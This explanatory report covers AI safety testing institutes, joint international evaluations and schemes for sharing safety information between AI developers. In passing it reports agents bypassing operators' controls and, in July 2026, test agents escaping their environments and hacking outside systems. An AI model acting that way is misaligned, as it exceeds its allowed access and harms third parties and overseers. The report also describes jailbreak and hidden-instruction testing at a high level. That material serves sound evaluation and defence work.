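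CAISI's halt in publishing seems to apply to findings about particular models and not to advice on methods. In October it issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls during training or testing. It wrote them with the NSA and CISA and drew on its experience of testing frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. On 24 November it asked for public comments on a draft guide to measuring how much a model helps its users, as announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI, and CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

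Senator Budd's office cites two of the earlier reports, CAISI's evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. The senator valued them because they warned American businesses about security weaknesses. DeepSeek had released its models openly, so CAISI could test them without the company's permission and was not bound by a confidentiality agreement. The halt therefore stopped reports that were among the easiest for CAISI to publish.

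CAISI has had no permanent director since July, when NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In October, CNA relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to its science and cyber directors. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others think the move could bring CAISI more influence and money.

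### UK AISI's arrangements

Britain's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers, so it also relies on developers' cooperation to get early access to models for testing, as with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Transformer, it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times as many staff.

The two published comparisons of CAISI's funding with UK AISI's use different figures for CAISI. Transformer counts about $15 million for 2026, adding $10 million from Congress to half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. It gives UK AISI six times as much, which implies $90 million. The Associated Press counts only the $10 million from Congress and says this is about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies $80 million. UK AISI therefore has roughly $80–90 million a year. A bill before Congress would give CAISI a basis in law and raise its funding to $20 million,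 still only about a quarter of the British figure.

With more staff and money, UK AISI can build its own tests, such as the simulated corporate network it used for Mythos Preview, and track successive models. That may partly explain why developers' system cards mention its findings more often than CAISI's. However, the cards are weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, because developers choose what to include and some of CAISI's testing is classified.

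Transformer also considers UK AISI more influential within its own government. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency. These ties complicate the concern about CAISI's move towards the White House, since the British institute's influence comes partly from its closeness to political leaders. But UK AISI published its evaluation of Mythos Preview, including the limits of its tests, so outsiders could judge the work. The halt to CAISI's reports prevents outsiders from judging its work in the same way.

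Neither institute can require developers to provide access. UK AISI's larger budget lets it do more with the access it gets, but would not help if a developer refused to provide a model or offered it for only two days.

### Research centres as outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding an outside check to the American framework without making the classified material public. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres, which universities or nonprofits run mainly for a government sponsor, to assess frontier models. The proposal names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

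A centre would act as an intermediary between the developer and the agencies. It would assess the model, and officials with security clearances would then make the final decision. The proposal takes this structure from FedRAMP, the programme through which the US government authorises cloud computing services. All four centres have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already have relationships with the agencies that the order puts in charge. Their sponsorship agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers and have no financial stake in whether a model counts as covered.

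The plan would also have NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners. A power company or software firm currently has no public standard for judging whether it qualifies for early access to a powerful model, or why a competitor received it. Published criteria would provide one even if the benchmark stayed secret, and would require few resources compared with a new layer of testing.

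The Federation of American Scientists accepts that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. These would save the expense of building a new institution, but the centres would still need enough AI specialists. A centre that only ran the benchmark could probably do so with its existing staff. A centre that tried to establish what a skilled attacker could do with the model would need a large team for almost the whole 30-day period, according to the expert estimates that Stein and colleagues collected.

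Finding time for the centre's work may be harder than funding it. If the work had to fit within the 30 days, the agencies would have less time for their own tests. If it took place before the 30 days began, it would lengthen the delay for developers, who had already pressed for a shorter review when the draft order allowed 90 days.

The centres would also be more independent of the developers than of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint and pay them. A centre could still catch technical errors, such as a faulty test or a badly chosen threshold, because its staff would see the classified material. It would be in a weaker position to challenge the NSA over a decision the department wanted to defend.

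## Joint testing by national institutes and consortia

CAISI and UK AISI test models under separate agreements with developers, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the two institutes would score the same model alike. In a joint exercise, several institutes share one test, which helps show how much of a score comes from the model and how much from how it was tested. Joint exercises also bring together languages and expertise that no single institute has.

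### The international network

National institutes run these exercises through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The US Commerce and State Departments launched it on 20 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the United States as its first chair, according to DataGuidance's *Departments of Commerce and State launch International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

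The network took its present name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and the UK became its coordinator. Like its British and American members, it dropped the word "safety" from its name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement.

The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the members agreed evaluators should state their objective before they start, describe their methods so that others can repeat the work, and give the uncertainty of their results. The members had not settled whether every evaluation needs a risk model, or how much to publish about tests of dangerous abilities.

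In 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first best-practice document, voluntary guidance for third-party evaluators. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers choosing a benchmark, keeping results comparable, drawing out a model's full ability, and logging and debugging. Most of these had caused problems in the network's own exercises.

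### One model, three institutes

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot on Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. They chose public benchmarks that leading models had nearly mastered, because they wanted to study the testing process rather than the model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* compares the scores they obtained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text.

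| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) | Prompts for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, then 96.2 after debugging | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, but their first scores were 6.5 points apart, the widest gap of all. By sharing their code and reading the model's answers together, the teams traced the differences to the limit on answer length and to how the software extracted the final answer from the text. Singapore's score then rose to within 0.2 points of the American one. The institutes described the updated results as aligned,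 although the British and American scores still differed by more than their stated margins of error combined.

The gap on SQuAD2.0 had a different cause. The American team scored 9.4 points higher than the British team because it spent more time refining its prompts. Neither score is wrong, but the British one is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American one to what a determined user could get. Debugging can't remove this kind of difference, so the institutes would have to agree beforehand which of the two to measure.

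### Safeguards in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which Singapore led in early 2025. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translations of about 700 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model out of its safeguards). They then tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

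Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests to see whether a different computing set-up affected the results. A third AI model judged every response, and human reviewers at the institutes checked its verdicts.

The reviewers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's, but Vij and colleagues don't say which model was which. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, with results within about 10–15% of the English ones. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, and at least one of the models gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

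The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15% of Telugu ones. In the most common type of disagreement, the judge approved a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. An institute relying on the judge alone could therefore have made an error in Japanese as large as the difference between languages it was trying to measure.

Human reviewers' verdicts also varied with local law. Canada's reviewers pointed out that one prompt testing whether a model would help infringe copyright concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

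The exercise has had some influence on developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) cites it as evidence that safety training can weaken in other languages.

### Testing agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025, dealt with AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two strands. Singapore led one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the other, on cybersecurity.

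For the first strand, the institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were innocent but exposed the agent to a hidden malicious instruction or a chance to leak data by mistake. The better agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the weaker one 23%. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 15–36% of tasks and a second on 23–41%.

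These pass rates measure both safety and competence. An agent failed an innocent task if it leaked a password or couldn't operate the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. Translation made this problem worse, because a tool could fail if a name was changed in the task but not in the tool. A low score in one language is therefore weak evidence of poor safeguards in that language.

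In the cybersecurity strand, UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models on two benchmarks of hacking challenges, Cybench and Intercode. After a common baseline run, each institute changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark made the biggest difference to the results. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools had no significant effect, and making the output more random worsened only one model's results. One model used up its computing allowance in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the allowance barely improved its results.

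Prompts seemed to matter much more in the pilot than in the cybersecurity tests, possibly because the American team in the pilot had tuned its prompts to the benchmark, while the cybersecurity teams only added general advice on reasoning. Moderate changes in wording may matter less than the effort a tester puts into improving a score.

The cybersecurity teams ran every task ten times. On Intercode, each model had mixed results on about half the tasks, solving them on some attempts and failing on others. A single run can therefore be misleading, yet the results reported for the multilingual exercise and the fraud and leakage strand came from single runs. In the cybersecurity tests, uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five may be enough for tests of this kind.

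In June 2026 the Singaporean and South Korean institutes published a smaller follow-up, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). They agreed on 12 everyday office and customer-service tasks but built separate test environments to see whether the environment affected the findings. They scored correctness and safety separately and recorded how often an agent failed before it reached the risky step. None of the three agents completed every task both correctly and safely, and agents that finished a task often mishandled data while doing it.

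The pilot was the only network-wide exercise that put different institutes' scores on the same test side by side. Singapore ran most of the later tests, which made results easier to compare across languages but provided little independent check on Singapore's methods. The Singapore–Korea design provides that check but requires building everything twice.

A gap of five or even ten points between published scores from CAISI and UK AISI therefore means little unless both institutes publish their settings and prompts. The pilot teams found their discrepancy only because they could share code and transcripts. That was easy with an open model, but a confidentiality agreement with a developer might prevent it. The network has worked mostly with open-weight models and has not yet shown that it can run a joint test on an unreleased model.

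### Who runs the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in the network's three published exercises. The leading institutes always ran the models and built the scoring tools. Several other members, such as Australia and France, ran models at least once. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs.

Kenya's role grew over time. In the second exercise, its staff reviewed and analysed the Kiswahili responses. In the third, they also wrote ten new fraud tasks, about 6% of the total, on dangers such as phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring method. Kenya could put its own concerns into the test, but the public record doesn't show that it could have repeated the test alone. National wealth doesn't fully explain Kenya's limited role, since Canada was in a similar position. The documents can't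 show whether either country wanted to run models.

Adan and colleagues also note that the AI judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, whose speakers had little control over the scoring tools. But in the second exercise, the judge was least reliable in Japanese, even though Japan ran its own tests and helped lead the exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). In Kiswahili, that judge and the human reviewers disagreed on at most 5% of responses. Control over the tools may help an institute notice such errors, but it doesn't prevent them.

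To spread control more widely, Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This would cost more and might produce less consistent results, but more institutes could then check a developer's claims themselves.

### Consortia of companies, universities and civil society

Only governments and the EU belong to the international network, while consortia also admit companies, universities and civil society groups. NIST launched the US AI Safety Institute Consortium in February 2024 with more than 200 such members. They signed research agreements with NIST, which led the work, and contributed expertise through five working groups on risk management, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. Joining didn't give a university access to the unreleased models that NIST tested under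 its agreements with developers.

MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of companies and academics, builds benchmarks that its members and others can share. Its working group on AI risk and reliability develops the safety benchmark AILuminate. A developer can run a shared benchmark on its own unreleased model without giving MLCommons access to the model, but the public then depends on the developer to report the score.

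Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, mainly produces guidance. Its *AI Safety in Practice* summarises a workshop it held with MLCommons in October 2024. Participants thought that the company that trains a model, the one that adapts it and the one that builds it into a product each need different tests. They also wanted testers to keep some test questions private.

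That kind of secrecy conflicts with the international network's principle that others should be able to repeat an evaluation. The institutes in the multilingual exercise published their questions, so anyone can check the work, but developers can also train on the questions. Canada's institute has since argued for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for dangerous material and for details that would spoil a test.

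### Civil society's influence on the questions

Civil society groups attended the network's Seoul meeting, but there is little sign that they have shaped its tests. In the multilingual exercise, 57% of the prompts came from MLCommons, 36% from Meta, which develops frontier models, and the rest from Japan's National Institute of Informatics. The participating institutes chose these prompt collections because they were reputable and fitted the planned categories. Civil society may have had some indirect influence through MLCommons, but no advocacy group or affected community chose what the exercise would measure.

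Outside organisations have played a larger part in the technical work. For the same exercise, Australia drew on researchers from its national science agency, the University of New South Wales, Gradient Institute, Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs. They helped run the test, though others had set most of its categories.

Members of the public had more freedom in a red-teaming challenge that Singapore ran with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence in late 2024. More than 350 people from nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The organisers set the topic, but participants could use their own knowledge of local prejudices.

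Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects and found that writing the questions doesn't by itself make a group independent. The research community Masakhane designed its own safety benchmark, Uhura, but ran it through developers' commercial services with free credits from OpenAI. Adan and colleagues rated only two projects as highly independent, and both controlled their computing resources as well as the test design. They acknowledge that the link between controlling computing resources and independence is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Even so, a group that relies on a developer's credits may be unable to test the next model once the credits run out.

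### Countries outside the network

India has an AI safety institute but isn't a member of the network, even though the agent exercise included Hindi and Telugu. China's absence matters more for frontier AI, because Chinese companies train some of the most capable models. Institutes elsewhere can test the models these companies release openly, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's, but they have no comparable way to test Chinese models before release.

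China has taken part in the international AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes the summits as having two tracks, a broad one that included China and a smaller one for US allies. The network's membership is closer to that of the smaller track.

Some Chinese researchers favour closer cooperation on testing. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written largely by the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Renmin University, calls on countries to coordinate their evaluations so that results are comparable and open to review. It also proposes joint checks on whether developers keep their safety commitments. Its co-leads include a Cambridge researcher, and staff from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed. The text disclaims any official position,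 so although it shows that some professionals in China are interested in such cooperation, it does not show that the government would let foreign institutes test Chinese models.

### Proposals for an international agency and an allied partnership

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safeguards for nuclear energy and inspects facilities. The new agency would set safety standards for frontier AI, monitor whether states and companies followed them, and help more countries to share in the benefits. He expects it to develop in five phases:

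1. National institutes evaluate the next generation of frontier models.
2. The international network sets up ways to share data and test together.
3. Governments use the AI summits to agree on common safeguards.
4. An agency begins to monitor compliance, at first by checking what companies publish.
5. Inspectors try out audits of the data centres where companies train models.

A separate agreement would let only countries with certified regulation import the most advanced AI chips, which would give governments a reason to join. This incentive would be weaker for a country that could make such chips itself.

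Belfield answers three objections. Critics say that governments agreed on how dangerous nuclear weapons were but don't agree about AI. He replies that many already see AI as a threat to national security and that evaluations will supply the missing evidence. Critics also say that software is too intangible to inspect. He accepts this for a finished model, but points out that training one takes huge data centres and chips from very few suppliers. The third objection is that the IAEA has failed, and he responds that it has been a success according to most assessments.

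His reply about data centres is persuasive for training, but inspectors there couldn't control copies of a model after its release. His reply about evidence is weaker, because evaluations can settle a dispute between governments only if both sides trust the scores. Three friendly institutes got reading scores more than nine points apart on a public benchmark, and rivals with secret tests would find it harder to agree.

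The first two phases have also only partly happened. National institutes test leading models, but separately. The network shares methods. The United States, its first chair, took no part in the 2025 agent exercise. Belfield discusses a less intrusive alternative from Trager and colleagues, which would certify countries' regulatory systems instead of inspecting individual companies and data centres.

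Belfield's allied partnership would go further and train frontier models itself. The United States, its allies and AI companies would begin with a pilot project, expand it if it worked, and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. He expects that only the richest companies and states will be able to afford training, and thinks a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than one led by a single company or country. He concedes that the case for all his proposals would be weaker if better algorithms or training spread over many sites reduced the need for giant data centres.

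The partnership would create a serious conflict of interest in evaluation, because governments that now test other people's models would partly own the model they were testing and have reasons to want it released. China might also see the project as an attempt by rivals to dominate the technology, which would make it harder to bring China into an international agency. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the partnership's last phase, after it has absorbed the other frontier projects.

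## Sharing safety information between competing companies

Belfield's partnership would end the rivalry between AI developers by merging their frontier projects into one. As long as the developers remain separate, each learns mainly from its own failures, and a flaw that one company has found and fixed may go unnoticed at another. Nuclear operators, airlines and banks have had the same problem, and each industry has found ways for competitors to share information about their failures.

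### Why companies withhold safety findings

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four things that discourage a developer from reporting. A report may show competitors how a model works, damage the company's reputation, or give useful evidence to someone who sues. A developer also has little reason to take these risks without some assurance that its rivals will do the same. A legal duty to disclose results doesn't necessarily help, because a company that must report bad results has a reason to test less rigorously.

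Competition law also discourages sharing. It restricts what rivals may agree on, so a company's lawyers may be wary of any meeting where competitors discuss unreleased products. Even without legal risk, the company that shares a finding bears the cost while its rivals get most of the benefit.

### Nuclear power

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to review one another's plants. A review works roughly as follows:

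1. About every two years, INPO staff and engineers from other companies' plants spend around two weeks at a plant, watching people work.
2. The team rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 and reports in confidence to the owner's chief executive.
3. At a private annual meeting, INPO shows the industry's chief executives how their plants compare.
4. The operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.
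5. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can read the reports but does not publish them. It keeps its own inspectors and its power to close a plant.

Confidentiality encourages staff to be frank with the reviewers. A federal appeals court strengthened it in 1992 by ruling that the regulator could withhold reports that INPO had submitted voluntarily.

Peer pressure has not always been enough. In the 1980s, INPO repeatedly warned Philadelphia Electric about the management of its Peach Bottom plant, with little effect. The company acted only after the regulator found control-room operators asleep on duty in 1987 and ordered the plant to shut down, which INPO had no power to do. INPO then pressed the board for changes, and the company's top executives left in 1988.

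INPO's chief executive, James Ellis, told the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that a typical nuclear plant had about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and now had none. Automatic shutdowns are a reasonable sign of how smoothly a plant runs, but the drop doesn't prove that peer review worked, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. Every American nuclear operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Fewer shutdowns also don't rule out a serious hidden fault. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's lid down to a thin steel lining. Both INPO's reviewers and the regulator's inspectors had missed the damage.

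### Aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

The FAA set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So NASA, which has no power over pilots, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends in a report with their name on a detachable strip. NASA's analysts read the report, call the reporter if they need more detail, return the strip and keep no record of the name. They alert the FAA and others to urgent hazards and add the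 anonymous report to a public database. The strip also gives the reporter some protection, because the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, although this doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

Such reports contain only what someone noticed and chose to write down, so the FAA launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme in 2007 to find other hazards. Airlines send data from their aircraft's flight recorders, along with internal safety reports, to the nonprofit MITRE, a neutral intermediary. MITRE searches the combined data for patterns, such as a runway where many crews approach too fast. An airline can compare its rate with the industry's but can't see any competitor's. The FAA receives pooled findings rather than individual airlines' records.

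NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. This is good evidence that people trust the system, but the number of reports doesn't measure whether flying has become safer, because it also rises when people become more willing to report. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint body of government and industry, estimates that the risk of death on American commercial flights fell 83% between 1998 and 2008. Little of this can be due to MITRE's programme, which began only near the end of the period. Better cockpit warning systems and training also contributed.

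Having the data doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then found in existing records 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other there. In 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had left the helicopter route in place.

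### Cybersecurity

Banks compete for customers but face the same hackers. In 1998 a presidential directive encouraged each critical industry to set up an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, and the banks opened theirs the following year. A bank that catches a malicious email extracts the technical details, such as the address of the attacker's server, removes any customer data, and sends the details to the centre. The centre can circulate them without naming the bank, and other members can then block the same attack.

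The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share such details with the government or each other. This protection covers claims under competition law, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains that the act also exempts the shared material from freedom-of-information requests and preserves legal privilege.

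These protections are still in force in early December 2026, but the law behind them expires on 11 December, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The law lapsed on 1 October 2025, and Congress has since revived it for short periods. The House's defence bill would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI, but the Senate had not begun to debate its own version of the bill by early November. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include limits on government pressure over online speech. The next temporary funding bill could include another short extension. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported on 30 November that such a bill seemed inevitable but that party leaders had not agreed on one.

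The lapse offers some evidence about how much the legal protection matters. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share intelligence on attacks, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. His impression comes from companies that already had sharing agreements and habits, so it is weak evidence about an industry that is only beginning to share.

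Legal protection hasn't guaranteed participation either. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of threat indicators shared through the department's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a major federal contributor withdrew. The law was in force throughout that period. Counts of indicators also measure activity rather than attacks prevented, and one useful indicator may be worth more than many outdated ones.

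### What pooled test results can show

Pooling is especially useful for rare failures, which a single company may never see in its own tests. Suppose a developer runs *n* independent tests of a model and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean tests, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. Five developers that each ran 1,000 clean tests could pool their results and lower the bound to 3/5,000, or 0.06%. For a million requests like those in the tests, the bound would fall from 3,000 failures to 600.

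The calculation assumes that all five models fail at the same rate. Suppose instead that four never fail and the fifth fails 0.25% of the time. The fifth has about an 8% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. If it does, the five companies would calculate an upper bound of 0.06%. This bound would be correct for the five models' average failure rate of 0.05%, but the fifth model's failure rate would be about four times the bound. Without the assumption of equal rates, each company can claim only the 0.3% bound that its own tests support.

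Pooling test results from different companies assumes that their systems fail at similar rates, which is often false for AI. Developers train their models on different data and add different safeguards, and a new version of a model may behave differently from the last. Airlines can pool data more easily because many of them fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports. The tests must also be independent, so a thousand rewordings of one dangerous request don't count as a thousand tests. Attackers search for the few requests that work, so a model that rarely fails ordinary tests may still be vulnerable to them.

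Sharing failures avoids most of these problems. If one developer discovers a way around its model's safeguards, the others can test the same method on their own models, so they don't need to assume that the models are alike. A reported failure also gives other companies something to fix, which is more useful than the reassurance that a clean record mostly provides.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, focuses on sharing information about problems of this kind. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. xAI and the leading Chinese developers are not members.

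In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share safety information voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out what it covers:

- **Vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks or ways of corrupting a model's training data.
- **Threats**, such as people trying to steal or tamper with a model, and the methods they use.
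- **Capabilities of concern**, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or an ability to act autonomously.

The agreement also bars the recipient from using the information for purposes unrelated to safety and security. A company may use a rival's jailbreak to build a safety test, improve its defences or create training data that closes a known safety gap. This rule addresses the fear of giving away trade secrets, although a company would find it hard to prove that a rival had broken it.

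According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum has also used its information-sharing agreement to develop test data and guidance on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve legitimate or harmful ends. It plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers next, and later with governments.

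The Forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" at its members but gives no figures. Outsiders can't tell how many items the companies shared, how quickly, or whether one company supplied most of them. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement isn't public either, so outsiders can't see how the Forum enforces it, if it does. Some secrecy is necessary, since a published list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. Publishing the number of jailbreaks shared, or the average time before other members fixed them, would reveal much less.

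Such a system should catch incidents like two from July 2026. OpenAI acknowledged that an agent under test had escaped its test environment and broken into outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes both incidents. Word of a near miss at one developer could have prompted the others to check how well they had isolated their own tests, just as a warning from United might have helped TWA. Neither company has said publicly whether it used the Forum to warn the others.

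The Forum also supports the AI Safety Fund, which launched in October 2023 with more than $10 million from the founding companies and several philanthropists. The fund gives grants to independent researchers for work such as developing evaluations and red-teaming methods. When the researchers publish their methods, every developer can use them without revealing anything about its own models. However, the fund is small, with an initial sum of about an eighth of what UK AISI spends in a year.

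### The Responsible Reporting proposal

The Forum's agreement so far circulates information only among its members. Kolt and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose a wider scheme that would also include governments and independent experts. What each recipient got would depend on the kind of information:

| Information | Government | Other developers | Independent experts |
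|---|---|---|---|
| How a developer trains and uses its models, including upcoming training runs | Yes | No | No |
| Test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards and risk management | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The scheme tries to remove each of the four deterrents. An incident report to competitors would describe the dangerous use but leave out the model's design and training, to protect trade secrets, and the developer's name, to protect its reputation. To persuade companies to join, only developers that contributed information would receive it, and each might pay a deposit that it would get back gradually by taking part in good faith. A government that wrote the scheme into law could also protect participants from liability arising from their reports and punish deliberate misreporting.

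Anonymity would be hard to achieve with so few frontier developers. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a report about an unusual test could identify the company that ran it. The rows of the table also overlap, because a new method of making a model follow instructions may be both a safeguard and a commercial advantage. A developer could label such a method commercially sensitive and keep it from its rivals.

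A harder problem is that, under the scheme, government officials would receive reports with the companies' names on them. In aviation, NASA receives the reports because pilots did not trust the agency that could punish them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will limit what they share if taking part exposes them to regulatory duties. The promised protection from liability would help, but only where the law provided it. A government may reasonably insist on knowing who was responsible for serious incidents. Separate channels would allow this, with compulsory named reports for serious harm and confidential reports for near misses. The Forum recommends this separation, although its members have an interest in keeping the compulsory category small.

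### Competition law

In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically, and examine most others to see whether they do competition more harm than good. A safety motive doesn't by itself make an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, low bids would endanger the public.

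Sharing technical warnings is fairly safe under antitrust law. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise concerns. They meant details such as attack signatures, not prices, output or business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that reports of model vulnerabilities and incidents resemble this kind of sharing. Discussions of release dates, training investment or the pace of development are much closer to an agreement to limit output.

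The issue became urgent in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the development of its most capable models. Each company is free to slow down by itself, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a coordinated slowdown could count as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing legal protections for joint research only partly cover it.

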